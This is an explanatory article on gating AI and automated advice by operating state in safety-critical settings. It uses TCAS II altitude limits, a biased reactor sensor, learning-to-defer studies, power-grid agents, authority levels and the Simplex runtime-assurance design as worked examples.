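# Gating AI advice on operating state in high-stakes decision support

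## The parts of a gated advisory system

In a gated advisory system, software proposes an action to a person, and a separate rule withholds or changes the proposal when current conditions make it unsafe to rely on. The people who receive the advice run chemical plants, fly aircraft, treat patients or operate power grids. They often have little time to act and few ways to check the advice themselves, so a wrong recommendation can do more harm than none. Much of the recent interest concerns advice from machine-learning models, but gated systems are older, and most airliners carry one.

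A gated advisory system has five parts. The *recommender* proposes an action or judgement. In an AI system it is typically a trained model, such as a language model that suggests which valve to close. *State monitors*, which are separate from the recommender, measure the operating state, meaning the current condition of the process, its sensors and data, the recommender and, in some designs, the user. The *gate* is the rule that uses these measurements to release, weaken, replace or withhold the recommendation. The user receives the recommendation unchanged when the gate is open and the *fallback* when it is closed. The fallback may be a weaker version of the advice, a warning alone, a standing procedure, a referral to a colleague or no output. The *reopening condition* specifies what must be true before the gate opens again.

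The recommender and the monitors both receive data from the process, preferably over separate routes so that one broken sensor cannot corrupt both the advice and the check on it. The recommender sends the gate a proposal, and the monitors send it readings, ideally each marked as valid or invalid. The gate combines these inputs and sends the user either the recommendation or the fallback. It must also store whether it is open or closed between decisions, because the test for reopening need not be the reverse of the test for closing.

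A gate can be far simpler than the recommender behind it. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (2026), a catalogue of ways to combine language models with rules, calls this arrangement "Model Proposes, Rules Dispose". A rule accepts the model's proposal, rejects it with a reason, or narrows what the model may propose. The catalogue recommends the pattern when designers can state which outcomes are admissible but not which is best. Safety engineers are often in that position. For example, they may know that an airliner should not dive at 800 feet without knowing the ideal escape manoeuvre.

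### TCAS II and its advice

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, TCAS II, warns pilots of nearby aircraft and, when a collision looks close, instructs them to climb or descend. Its advice comes from fixed rules rather than a trained model, which makes the gate easy to see. This class of equipment is known internationally as ACAS. European Union (2025) rules require turbine-powered aeroplanes that weigh more than 5,700 kg at take-off, or that may carry more than 19 passengers, to have either version 7.1 of the collision-avoidance logic or the newer ACAS Xa.

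The recommender works from the replies of other aircraft's transponders. As the FAA, the US aviation regulator, explains in its booklet *Introduction to TCAS II Version 7.1*, the logic relies mainly on time rather than distance. It estimates the seconds left until two aircraft are at their closest, a quantity known as tau:

tau = 3600 × range in nautical miles ÷ closing speed in knots

Two aircraft 5 nautical miles apart and closing at 600 knots have a tau of 30 seconds. A similar calculation gives the time until they are at the same altitude. When both times fall below a first pair of thresholds, the pilots get a *traffic advisory*, which prompts them to look for the other aircraft. When both fall below a second, shorter pair, they get a *resolution advisory*, which recommends a manoeuvre. To choose it, the logic projects a climb and a descent, compares the vertical separation each would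 give, and picks the mildest manoeuvre that gives enough separation. An ordinary "descend" advisory calls for about 1,500 feet per minute. If the other aircraft then moves so that this descent no longer gives enough separation, an "increase descent" advisory raises the rate to 2,500 feet per minute.

Pilots must follow a resolution advisory even against an air traffic controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft, according to the *ACAS Guide* (2025) from EUROCONTROL, the European air-navigation organisation. The logic is designed for pilots who begin to respond within five seconds. That leaves them poorly placed to catch bad advice, so most of the filtering has to happen before the advice reaches the cockpit.

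### A descent through the altitude limits

TCAS II works out how to avoid another aircraft by comparing the pressure altitudes of the two aircraft, which are measured on a common scale. Pressure altitude doesn't show how far away the ground is, so a "Descend" advisory can be right for avoiding the traffic and still send the aircraft into a hill. A separate instrument, the radio altimeter (also called a radar altimeter), measures height above the ground by bouncing a radio signal off the terrain below.

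The gate removes advice according to height above ground. EUROCONTROL gives a nominal limit for each type of advice. The actual limit is 100 feet lower for descending aircraft and 100 feet higher for climbing ones.

| Advice | Nominal limit | Stops, when descending | Returns, when climbing | What remains below the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Increase descent" | 1,550 ft | 1,450 ft | 1,650 ft | "Descend" |
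| "Descend" | 1,100 ft | 1,000 ft | 1,200 ft | An instruction not to climb |
| All resolution advisories | 1,000 ft | 900 ft | 1,100 ft | A traffic advisory |
| Spoken traffic advisories | 500 ft | 400 ft | 600 ft | The traffic display only |

Suppose an airliner nears 1,500 feet above ground with an "increase descent" advisory in force. At 1,450 feet the gate weakens it to "descend". At 1,000 feet the advisory becomes an instruction not to climb, with the spoken words "monitor vertical speed". At 900 feet it disappears altogether and a silent traffic advisory takes its place. The pilots do not hear "clear of conflict", the usual sign that the danger has passed, because it may not have: EUROCONTROL advises crews in this position to keep watching for the other aircraft and to seek help from the controller. (The FAA booklet prints 1,450 feet rather than 1,550 for "increase descent". That is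 the lower edge of the European band, so the two agree for an aircraft on its way down.)

The steps make sense given how quickly each manoeuvre uses up height. An aircraft at 1,550 feet is 37 seconds from the ground if it descends at 2,500 feet per minute, and 62 seconds away at an ordinary 1,500 feet per minute. By 1,100 feet, the ordinary descent leaves only 44 seconds. A single cut-off at 1,550 feet would rule out "descend" advice for 450 feet in which it is still usable, while one at 1,100 feet would permit steep dives too close to the terrain. Withdrawing the strongest advice first avoids both problems. The steps are uneven, though, and at 1,500 feet per minute the stage between 1,000 and 900 feet lasts four seconds.

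EUROCONTROL also says the low-altitude limits keep advice from distracting the crew in critical phases of flight. Terrain does not explain why even "climb" advice stops at the last limit, since a climb takes the aircraft away from the ground.

The band around each limit keeps the gate from switching repeatedly over uneven ground. An aircraft in level flight about 1,000 feet above rolling country has a radio height that keeps crossing the limit, so with a single threshold the gate would open and close at every ridge. The remedy, called *hysteresis*, is to use different thresholds for closing and reopening, so that small changes in height around the limit have no effect. A descending aircraft keeps its resolution advisories until 900 feet, while one climbing away from a runway has none until 1,100. In level flight, the threshold that applies depends on whether the aircraft last climbed or descended.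 The drawback is that two aircraft at the same height can have different protection, and a pilot cannot tell from the height alone whether advice is available. Choosing where to set the thresholds is a harder problem, which the width of the band does not solve.

A reopening condition can be based on time instead of height. TCAS II issues only traffic advisories while a ground-proximity or wind-shear warning is sounding and for ten seconds after it ends. A timer suits this case because the crew is likely still busy with the recovery when the warning stops.

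A closed gate can leave people at risk even when it works as written. *Low level events* (2016), an ACAS II Bulletin from EUROCONTROL, describes a Fokker F27 on final approach while a light aircraft crossed the airfield. The Fokker's crew got a traffic advisory at about 875 feet above ground. The two aircraft passed 0.14 nautical miles (about 260 metres) apart at almost the same altitude, and neither pilot saw the other. The encounter met the criteria for a resolution advisory, but ACAS II issued none because the Fokker was below 900 feet.

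A *false closure* is an error in which the gate withholds advice that should have been released. When TCAS II gives no resolution advisory to a descending aircraft below 900 feet, that is not a false closure, because its designers decided in advance to withhold all resolution advisories in that state. Whether they chose the right threshold is a separate question. A *missed closure* is the opposite error, in which the gate stays open in a state that called for withholding advice. SKYbrary's *TCAS II RA at Very Low Altitude* (2022) reports a case in which a resolution advisory appeared at about 100 feet after what seems to have been a radio-altimeter data fault.

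### What a gate may read

Some gates use a simple reading such as height above ground. Others use *process mode*, the phase or configuration of the controlled system, such as start-up, steady running or landing. Some TCAS II installations rule out "climb" in the landing configuration or at high altitude, where the aircraft may lack the performance to comply, and the logic then searches for another escape manoeuvre.

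*Data validity* concerns the measurements themselves. According to the FAA, the TCAS II performance monitor checks many of the inputs from other aircraft systems and alerts the pilot to a failure. It can also disable some or all TCAS functions, and it restores them once the failure has gone.

*Novelty* is how far the current input is from the cases developers used to build and test the recommender. The *state of the user* includes attention, fatigue and workload. TCAS II does not measure the pilots' state, but its lowest limit for resolution advisories uses height as a rough stand-in, because a crew at 700 feet is usually busy taking off or landing.

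*ADMITBench* (2026), a framework for evaluating language-model advice in industry, bases its test on four things: the available evidence, the operating context, the physical state and the *authority level*. The authority level determines whether the system may use its output to explain, to propose an action for approval or to act within limits. It matters because the same statement about opening a valve may be acceptable as an explanation but not as an action, even when the plant readings are identical.

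All these readings help determine whether the recommender is inside its *operating envelope*, the set of conditions for which developers have shown it fit to advise. (In transport the usual term is operational design domain.) For TCAS II the envelope is largely a set of numerical limits. EUROCONTROL gives closing speeds of up to 1,200 knots above roughly 10,000 feet and 500 knots below, and relative vertical speeds of up to 10,000 feet per minute. The system is also deterministic (the same inputs always produce the same advice), and its developers tested it in millions of simulated encounters. The safety studies in the FAA booklet still predicted that TCAS II would cause some near-collisions, while cutting the total to less than a tenth of what it would be without the system.

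A learned recommender has no such list. Its accuracy figure is measured on the cases in the test set and is little guide to its performance on others. A model that did well on a plant's steady operation may never have been tested on a restart after a partial shutdown. It will still make a recommendation during the restart, and may word it just as confidently.

*Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026), a proposal for how organisations should divide decisions between managers and AI, treats a system's reported confidence and its statistical reliability in past validation as separate variables. A gate that uses only reported confidence offers no protection against a recommender that is confidently wrong. The validation record is better evidence, but it describes past conditions, so it helps only if monitors of process mode and novelty establish that present conditions are similar.

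The parts that monitor the operating state should be separate from the recommender, since a model that gets a situation wrong is likely to be wrong about its own reliability too. In *OperAItor* (2026), a framework for handling faults in a simulated chemical plant, a monitoring module supplies statistics on abnormal behaviour and process trends, and a separate language model downstream generates the operator's action. The readings there help shape the proposed action. A gate also uses readings to stop an action that has already been proposed.

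*IndustryAssetEQA* (2026) is a system that answers questions about industrial equipment maintenance. A verifier with fixed rules compares each answer, and the records it cites, with a store of past events. Before any recommendation appears, a safety gate uses the verifier's report to check the consistency of the evidence and the level of risk, and it sends doubtful cases to a person. These checks can catch answers that contradict the records, but if the records came from a failed sensor, the answer and the evidence may agree and both be wrong. A gate of this kind therefore still needs a monitor on the data.

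## How gating differs from refusal, abstention and human review

A gate withholds advice because of the operating state. *Refusal* means that a system declines a request because of the request's content. For example, a chatbot for plant operators might refuse to explain how to disable a relief valve. *Abstention* means that a model gives no answer when its own confidence is too low. *Human review* means that a person examines each output before anyone acts on it. In advisory systems, the reviewer is often the person who asked for the advice.

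| Scheme | What triggers it | Who or what decides | What the user sees | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The content of the request or the answer | The model's training or a content filter | A message declining to help | Ordinary requests in unsafe conditions |
| Abstention | Low confidence | A threshold on the model's own score | No answer, or a referral to an expert | Confident errors |
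| Human review | Every output | A person | The advice, to accept or reject | Errors that look plausible on the available information |
| Gating | Conditions measured outside the model | A rule that uses monitor readings | The recommendation or the fallback | Conditions that no monitor measures, and bad advice in good conditions |

### A reactor with a biased pressure sensor

Suppose a chemical reactor must stay below 12 bar. Its pressure sensor has drifted and reads 1.5 bar low, so the control room sees 9.5 bar when the true pressure is 11 bar. An operator asks an AI adviser how to increase output. The adviser proposes raising the temperature set-point (the target that the controller holds) by 4°C and predicts this will add 1.3 bar. The display would then show 10.8 bar, which is within the limit, while the true pressure would be 12.3 bar, which is above it.

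Refusal does not help here because operators routinely ask how to raise output and 4°C is an ordinary answer. The same exchange would be harmless with a working sensor, so a filter that checks only the text cannot distinguish the two situations.

Abstention probably does nothing either. All the adviser's inputs look normal, and its confidence may be 96% against a threshold of 90%.

Human review depends on what the operator knows besides the displayed reading. The operator also sees 9.5 bar on the display, and the proposal is sensible at that pressure. An operator who remembers that a technician replaced the sensor yesterday, or who has just seen a gauge on the vessel, might stop it.

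A gate catches the error if one of its monitors measures pressure independently. If a second sensor reads 11 bar against the first sensor's 9.5, and the rule tolerates a difference of 0.3 bar, the gate closes without anyone having to work out which sensor is wrong. It would also close if the second sensor were faulty and the advice were sound, which would be a false closure. The gate would stay open if one blocked pipe fed both sensors the same wrong pressure. A gate whose only monitor measured novelty would also stay open, because 9.5 bar is a familiar reading.

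### Why a confident model can have bad data

The adviser's proposal is correct for a reactor at 9.5 bar, and its 96% confidence may be too. A model is *calibrated* when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right. Calibration measured with working sensors does not apply once one of them has drifted.

A better model does not fix measurements that no longer represent the process. *LLM-Guided Measurement Credibility Correction for Trustworthy Industrial Process Inference* (2026) points out that advances in industrial prediction mainly improve how a model uses its measurements, and rarely test whether those measurements still represent the process. It proposes checking their credibility before they enter the model.

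A biased sensor can sometimes lower a model's confidence. If pressure and temperature normally rise together, 9.5 bar may be an odd reading at the present temperature, and a model with good uncertainty estimates might abstain. Experiments on degraded images suggest that designers should not rely on this. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 image models on satellite pictures with simulated cloud and other degradation. Under the heaviest cloud, mean accuracy fell to 0.15, yet a rule that abstained at low confidence let nearly every prediction through. Neither rescaling the confidence scores nor averaging several models counteracted the decline. A Gaussian-process classifier roughly halved the calibration error under severe cloud but tripled it on clean images. These results come from satellite pictures, not plant data, but heavy cloud is a gross change to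 the input, and a drifting sensor that still gives plausible readings is probably harder to detect from confidence alone.

According to *Towards Intrinsically Calibrated Uncertainty Quantification in Industrial Data-Driven Models via Diffusion Sampler* (2026), industrial models that output a single value, without accounting for measurement noise or limited data, often make overconfident and incorrect predictions.

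For automated laboratories, *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) recommends detecting drift from measurements instead of from the confidence of the software that chooses the experiments. The laboratory defines a trigger before the run begins, then measures stable reference samples between the experimental ones. If a reference result meets the trigger, the laboratory pauses the optimisation, recalibrates, and measures the references again before resuming. This is a gate with a reopening condition, and it also applies to earlier data, since the laboratory quarantines every observation since the last valid check. A plant that discovered the biased pressure sensor would have the same reason to revisit advice its operators had already followed.

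### Learning to defer

Research on models that may decline to answer goes back to Chow (1970), who studied the trade-off between accuracy and the share of cases rejected. The usual method applies the same fixed penalty to every rejected case, whoever handles it next. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) objected that someone still has to decide those cases, and may do worse on them than the model. In their example, a melanoma detector does poorly on non-pigmented melanomas, and passing those cases to a doctor makes sense only if the doctor does better on them.

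Their alternative, *learning to defer*, trains the choice between model and expert. Let s be 0 when the model decides a case and 1 when the expert does. Training minimises this sum over all cases:

total loss = Σ [(1 − s) × model's loss + s × expert's loss]

Ordinary abstention uses a constant where deferral to an expert uses the expert's loss. The two methods therefore differ only when the expert is more reliable on some cases than on others.

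Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, showed that when all errors count equally, the best rule is to defer whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right as the model's best answer. They also gave a training objective that leads to this rule given unlimited data and an unrestricted model. Using it requires adding only one output, for "defer", to an existing model.

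Mozannar and Sontag show that training the model together with the deferral rule can work better than training the model first, estimating the expert's reliability separately, and giving each case to whichever of the two has the higher score. Suppose the cases fall into two groups, the expert is perfect on the larger one, and the model is too simple to fit both. A model trained alone fits a compromise between the groups and may do badly on each. With joint training, the larger group can go to the expert and the model can fit the smaller one well.

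Madras and colleagues call s a "gating variable", but it is not a gate in the sense used here. The rule that sets s uses the model's input and, in some versions, its prediction. In the reactor example, the rule would receive the same 9.5 bar as the adviser. In both papers, the expert may have information the model lacks, such as the reading from the gauge on the vessel, but the rule still cannot detect that the gauge and the sensor disagree today. At most, it can learn from past cases that experts tend to do better on similar inputs.

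Both papers also relied largely on simulated experts, and real experts change. Later methods cover several experts at once, as *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) recounts. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) addresses experts whose reliability varies over time. Its deferral rule uses a recent history of the expert's right and wrong answers, and it adapted better than earlier methods in tests on image classification, medical diagnosis and hate-speech detection. Because that history is evidence from outside the model, the method is closer to a gate that monitors the user.

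### CoDoC

Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), mainly at Google and DeepMind, tested deferral on a large set of medical images in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*. *Nature Medicine* published a version of the work in 2023. Hospitals usually cannot retrain a diagnostic model, because regulation or the manufacturer keeps it fixed, so their system, CoDoC, works as a wrapper that needs only the model's confidence score.

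To set up CoDoC, developers collect past cases with the model's score, the clinicians' opinion and the true diagnosis. They estimate the scores at which clinicians outperform the model, and smooth the estimates because there are few confirmed cases of disease. New scans with those scores go to clinicians. For all other scans, the model's decision stands with no clinician involved, so CoDoC has more authority than a system that only advises.

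The main test used screening mammograms from 25,856 women in England, 414 of whom had confirmed breast cancer within 39 months. The standard procedure there uses two readers, plus arbitration where needed. CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives at the same detection rate and reduced clinicians' readings per case by 66%, from 2.1 to 0.7. With a different manufacturer's model and American data, it correctly cleared 90.9% of women without cancer, compared with 84.5% for radiologists and 70.0% for the model alone. It detected the same share of cancers as the radiologists, though the test set contained only about 30 cancers.

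In tuberculosis screening in Dhaka, CoDoC reduced false positives by 5–15% with three of five commercial products but brought no gain with the other two. To test whether any confidence-based rule could have helped those two, the researchers trained the deferral rule on the test answers themselves. It still barely improved on the products alone, which were already much better than the radiologists.

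CoDoC can adapt to a lasting change. When the researchers applied one mammography model to a new American population, its accuracy fell, but after they tuned the deferral rule on local cases, the combined system beat both the model and the radiologists. Someone has to know about the change and gather local cases with confirmed diagnoses before the rule can be tuned, so tuning would not help with a scanner that developed a fault that morning. All the results also come from simulations on past records, in which the researchers assumed that clinicians read the scans without seeing the AI's output.

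Later work has been less favourable to learned deferral. Wundram and Baumgartner (2025), in *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?*, compared two learned methods with five simpler ones that defer when uncertainty passes a threshold. The task was to detect glaucoma in 101,442 eye photographs. One learned method mostly deferred photographs that showed glaucoma, whether or not it would have classified them correctly. On noisy photographs, it tended to defer those it had classified correctly and keep those it had misclassified. Some of the threshold methods did better. But on photographs from a camera absent from the training data, no model classified well enough for a deferral test to be meaningful. A gate could handle that case by checking the camera against a list of validated cameras.

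*CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* builds on CoDoC's idea of dividing cases between model and clinician, and applies it to liver scarring. Radiologists were better at diagnosing cirrhosis and the model at diagnosing early disease. The combined system needed 73.7–92.0% fewer radiologist assessments.

### How well people catch wrong advice

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, distinguish three increasingly demanding roles for a human overseer: taking over when the AI fails, detecting and overriding its errors, or working with it so well that the pair outperforms either alone. Detecting and overriding errors depends on whether the errors are detectable, whether the person has the skill, and whether the available intervention works. The reactor operator may have the skill and can decline the proposal, but nothing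 on the display reveals the error.

Human reviewers can miss even detectable errors. *TechDispatch #2/2025*, a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), warns of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept an output because a machine produced it. It cites a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestion was wrong, even among experienced radiologists. The paper adds that people may hesitate to override a system because they fear the consequences if it proves right.

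*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a randomised simulation from 2026, reports a more encouraging result. Physicians listed the correct diagnosis among their top three in 105 of 140 consultations with AI help (75%) and 78 of 120 without it (65%). But physicians could show the same gain by accepting every suggestion from a usually accurate system. Designers need to know what share of wrong recommendations people catch before counting human review as a safeguard, and neither this average nor the radiologists' loss of accuracy measures that share.

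Using another language model as the reviewer can make outcomes worse, as it did in some of the configurations that *OperAItor* tested on a simulated chemical plant.

The best argument for keeping a person in the loop is that people notice things no monitor measures. An operator may smell solvent or hear a pump that sounds wrong. Dvijotham and colleagues acknowledge that a radiologist who reads a chest X-ray for tuberculosis may spot another disease that the screening software does not classify. If the radiologist stopped looking, accuracy figures for tuberculosis alone would not show the loss. The argument is strongest for unforeseen conditions, because designers can install monitors only for conditions they have thought of. It also depends on the person having time to check. A control-room operator can often delay a set-point change for ten minutes and ask a colleague to check a gauge, but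 a pilot with a TCAS II resolution advisory cannot wait.

Software can use some of what people know. *Open-Ended Scenario Reasoning for Specialist Model Adaptation* (2026) describes ROAM, which uses a language model to correct estimates of quantities that a plant does not measure continuously. ROAM uses shift logs, maintenance records and process signals to assess whether an error more likely comes from a biased measurement or a real change in the process. It could in principle detect yesterday's sensor replacement. When the records are unclear or the signals conflict, ROAM reduces its correction or returns to the original estimate, whereas a gate could withhold the estimate.

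### Overlaps and combinations

The boundary between abstention and gating is not always sharp. *Probabilistic Machine Learning for Uncertainty-Aware Diagnosis of Industrial Systems* (2025) describes a fault-diagnosis system in which a detector rejects inputs unlike the training data. Ordinary measurement noise alone does not cause a rejection. The detector is a separate component, as a state monitor should be, but it still relies on the data being diagnosed, so it might reject an impossible pressure but would probably accept a plausible reading of 9.5 bar.

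Abstention can also lead to new evidence. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) tests medical language models that may give a decision, ask for more information or pass the case to a clinician. Separating the last two options revealed differences between models that a single "abstain" option had hidden. In the reactor example, asking for the reading on the vessel's own gauge would expose the fault, but a confident adviser has no reason to ask. A gate could require that reading before releasing any proposal that would bring the reactor near its pressure limit.

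Designers can use all four schemes together. A content filter screens the request, monitors check the data, a confidence threshold removes doubtful proposals, and the operator reviews what remains. SHRUG-FM, a system by Lehmann and colleagues that maps floods, landslides and burn scars, combines some of these schemes. It abstains based on both geophysical signs of unfamiliar conditions and the model's own uncertainty. The EDPS argues that a system needs safeguards to stop it from working beyond its intended function, even when operators know its limits.

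Each added check stops some good advice. If three checks each wrongly stop 5% of sound recommendations, independently, the user loses about 14% of them. The gain in safety is harder to calculate because the checks may miss the same errors. If a confidence threshold and an operator each miss 20% of wrong recommendations, and their misses are independent, 4% get past both. But when the model and the operator rely on the same faulty pressure reading, both are likely to miss the resulting errors, and the figure could be close to 20%.

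## Where the gate sits in the system

A gate can act at four points in an advisory system. Its position determines what information it can use and how finely it can intervene.

| Position | Order of steps | Effect of a closed gate |
|---|---|---|
| Before the recommender | Monitors → gate → recommender → user | The recommender does not run |
| After the recommender | Recommender and monitors → gate → user | One proposal stops or changes |
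| Between recommenders | Monitors → gate → chosen recommender → user | Another recommender takes over, or the fallback if none fits |
| Around its authority | Monitors → gate → permitted type of output → user | The system may explain but not propose actions |

### Before the recommender

In the simplest design, the recommender stays idle whenever the monitors report an unsuitable state. This takes little computing time, and bad proposals can't reach the user by another route because none are generated. But the gate's decision depends only on the state, so it blocks harmless advice such as "check the gauge" along with dangerous advice such as "open the valve fully". The design also leaves no record of what the recommender would have proposed, which makes false closures hard to count.

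TCAS II withholds advice when the aircraft is dangerously low. Software for power grids often does the opposite, consulting the recommender only when trouble is near. The best-known examples come from Learning to Run a Power Network, a series of competitions started by the French grid operator RTE, in which software agents try to keep a simulated grid running. The agents act on the grid directly, relieving overloaded lines mainly by changing how substations connect them, but in *PowRL*, Chauhan, Baranwal and Basumatary (2022) describe the long-term aim as a recommender for human operators.

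The monitor in these systems measures line loading, the flow on a line as a fraction of its capacity. According to *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026), a value close to one means the line is near its thermal limit, and a persistent overload may disconnect it. The gate uses the highest loading anywhere on the grid.

*Learning Topology Actions for Power Grid Control* (Hassouna, Holzhüter et al., 2025) uses a simulated grid with 118 substations and 186 lines that advances in five-minute steps. A line drops out if its loading stays above 100% for three steps in a row, which can start a cascade of failures. The trained agent therefore becomes active when the highest loading passes 90%. Below that, the software leaves the grid alone, or restores its standard layout if that would not push the highest loading above 80%. The gap between 80% and 90% serves the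 same purpose as hysteresis.

PowRL first simulates leaving the grid alone, and calls on the trained agent only if the predicted loading exceeds a safety threshold. Chauhan and colleagues suggest lowering the threshold, so that the agent intervenes more often, when the grid is under severe attack from the competition's opponent, which disconnects lines. In normal conditions it is usually best to keep the starting layout, and random changes can black out the grid within a few steps. But a policy of never intervening had an expected survival rate of only about 24% on one competition's test set. PowRL scored 61.5 in that competition's online test, just ahead of the original winner's 61.1, but the score reflects the combined effect of the agent, the threshold and several other rules.

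More recent work keeps this division of labour. The agent in *Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (2026) intervenes only when the grid enters a hazardous regime. Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026), in *Learning to Run Power Networks*, concluded that reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) is not enough by itself and needs a few grid-specific rules.

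Whether high loading should open or close the gate depends on what would happen without advice. Operators can do without advice when the grid is healthy, but an overloaded grid may fail if nobody acts. The recommender may also be unreliable during an overload, because several simultaneous faults can create conditions its developers never tested. A gate for human operators would probably need two limits, one that opens it when loading is high and another that closes it when the grid leaves the tested conditions.

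### After the recommender

A gate placed after the recommender can use both the operating state and the proposed advice, so it can block one kind of advice and allow another. TCAS II does this when it blocks "increase descent" but still permits "descend".

The agent that Hassouna and colleagues built also has a gate in this position. Once loading passes 90%, the trained model ranks the possible changes to the grid. The software works down the list, discards infeasible changes, and simulates the others one at a time. It carries out the first that would bring the highest loading below 90%, so a poor first choice does no harm if a better one is further down.

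If no change passes the test, the agent does nothing. Suppose the highest loading is 115% and the best available change would reduce it to 93%. The rule rejects that change, and after three steps the overloaded line disconnects. A test that compared the change with doing nothing would have accepted it. The gate needs a standard for each proposal, but the obvious one, whether the proposal solves the problem, is too strict when only partial solutions exist.

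Checking outputs also takes time and requires a way to predict their consequences. Prediction is easier for a switching action, which a simulator can run directly, than for a paragraph of advice from a language model. Designers may have to make the model output its proposal in a fixed format before any rule can test it.

### Between several recommenders

A plant might have one model for start-up and another for steady running. The gate then selects the model that its developers validated for the current state.

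Spotorno, Fröhlich and Campos (2026), in *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale*, propose a design of this type called HYDRA. It combines models that estimate how a physical system behaves, rather than models that give advice, but the same structure would work for both. Each specialist model has a declared domain, and its developers freeze it after validation. A component called the governor uses recent observations to give each specialist a weight. The output is the weighted sum of the specialists' outputs:

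output = Σ (weight of specialist k × output of specialist k), where the weights add up to 1

Giving one specialist a weight of 1 selects it outright. A separate monitor triggers the fallback when no specialist explains the observations well. The trigger depends on the size of the prediction error, how widely the governor has spread the weights, and how long the mismatch has lasted.

This arrangement can keep advice available when a change of state would close the gate on a single recommender. It also makes updates easier to test. Adding a specialist leaves the others unchanged, so most of the evidence for them still holds, but developers must retest the governor and the monitor.

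The main danger is choosing the wrong specialist, since the user then gets confident advice from a model built for other conditions. This is most likely during transitions, such as a patient waking from sedation, when neither specialist may fit. Blending two specialists doesn't necessarily help. The average of "climb" and "descend", for example, is level flight, which may be the one choice that leads to a collision. Spotorno and colleagues accept a blend only if the intermediate result makes physical sense and stays within a shared set of safe outputs. HYDRA is a proposal without experimental results, so it is unclear how often its governor would choose badly.

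### Around the recommender's authority

The fourth kind of gate changes what the system may do with its output. *ADMITBench* defines three authority levels:

| Level | What the system may do |
|---|---|
| A0, advisory | Explain, set priorities, recommend checks and suggest escalation, but not issue executable instructions to change the plant |
| A1, supervised | Propose limited corrective actions for a person to approve, once the procedure's preconditions hold |
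| A2, constrained autonomous | Propose actions from a predefined set within the operating envelope, subject to hard safety and authority limits |

Authority may narrow during an episode if the evidence deteriorates, conditions become abnormal or site policy requires it. It cannot widen because the model's output indicates that a broader action is necessary. A model that has misdiagnosed a fault may also be wrong about how urgent it is, so this restriction prevents it from gaining authority just when it should have less. *Hybrid AI Patterns* describes a similar principle, in which acceptance of a model's statement depends on evidence the rules can check, and the model's confidence is only recorded.

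One *ADMITBench* test case, involving a distillation column, requires the system to escalate the problem instead of manipulating the plant. A proposed action that would have worked still fails the test if it exceeds the system's authority. *ADMITBench* applies these rules and its other checks to recorded responses. It does not control what operators see in a running plant.

Limiting the system's authority lets the user keep the diagnosis when the system can no longer recommend an action. But a diagnosis can amount to a recommendation. An operator who reads that a cooling valve has stuck shut and the reactor will overheat in four minutes hardly needs to be told what to do. Level A0 limits the form of the advice more than its influence on the operator, so a wrong diagnosis can still cause a wrong action.

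*Proposal of an AI-Based Support Assistant for the ALICE-FIT Detector Setup* (Mermer, Muszyński and colleagues, 2025) describes a planned system whose authority would grow in stages. It would help operators at CERN, the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, run a detector that supplies timing and trigger signals to the ALICE experiment. ALICE cannot collect physics data without this detector. In the first pilot, the assistant could read measurements, alarm histories and manuals but not send commands. The developers would later add "Quick Commands", pre-approved procedures with limited parameters, such as resetting a particular group of electronics boards.

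Each command has three safeguards. Only users with the right role can see or trigger it. The assistant explains the command and shows the low-level operations involved, and the operator must confirm it. The command service also checks the command's preconditions against the current state of the control system and the equipment. An unexpected beam condition or a conflicting alarm blocks the command, and the operator gets a notice.

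If this last check runs after the operator confirms, it also catches changes made while the operator was reading. But it applies only to commands. If an operator followed a written suggestion and reset the boards by hand, the assistant's state check would not apply, though the detector's own interlocks might. The proposal contains no results yet.

An AI tool's authority can also depend on its track record. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, by Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, describes GridOptions as one of the first AI decision-support tools in a power-grid control room. The tool suggests ways to prevent congestion up to 24 hours ahead, and people carry out every action. Leyli-abadi and colleagues would consider more advanced modes only after the tool has proved reliable, robust and explainable. That evidence sets the upper limit on the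 tool's authority, and the operating state could still reduce that authority from hour to hour.

### The Simplex architecture

The strongest guarantees for gates come from *runtime assurance*, the practice of monitoring an unverified component in operation and switching to a trusted one when safety is at risk. Its classic design is the Simplex architecture, which Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, set out in a tutorial. In one common version it works as follows:

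1. The advanced controller proposes a command. It may be a neural network, complex software or a human pilot.
2. The monitor predicts the state that the command would produce.
3. The monitor tests whether a simpler, verified backup controller could keep the system safe from that state onwards.
4. If it could, the switch passes the command to the machine. If not, the switch sends the backup controller's command instead.
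5. The cycle repeats, and the advanced controller regains control when a release condition holds.

The third step tests whether the system could still recover, which is stricter than testing whether it is safe now. A car driving towards a wall can stop in time only if

speed² ≤ 2 × braking deceleration × distance to the wall

At 30 metres per second, with brakes that slow it by 8 metres per second every second, the car needs about 56 metres to stop. When it is 40 metres from an obstacle, it hasn't hit anything yet, but no controller can prevent the crash. The backup has to take over while there are still at least 56 metres left.

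An *unlatched* system returns control as soon as the danger condition clears, so it may switch back and forth rapidly. A *latched* system waits for a separate condition, such as a fixed time or a person's approval.

The US Air Force's F-16 fighters carry a system of this kind, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS). The pilot is the advanced controller, and the backup is a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the wings level and pulls up. The system's developers ranked "do no harm" first among their requirements, followed by "do not interfere" and then "prevent collisions". The backup therefore has its own gate, which must keep it from activating during landing or aerial refuelling, at very low speed, or when a subsystem it depends on has failed.

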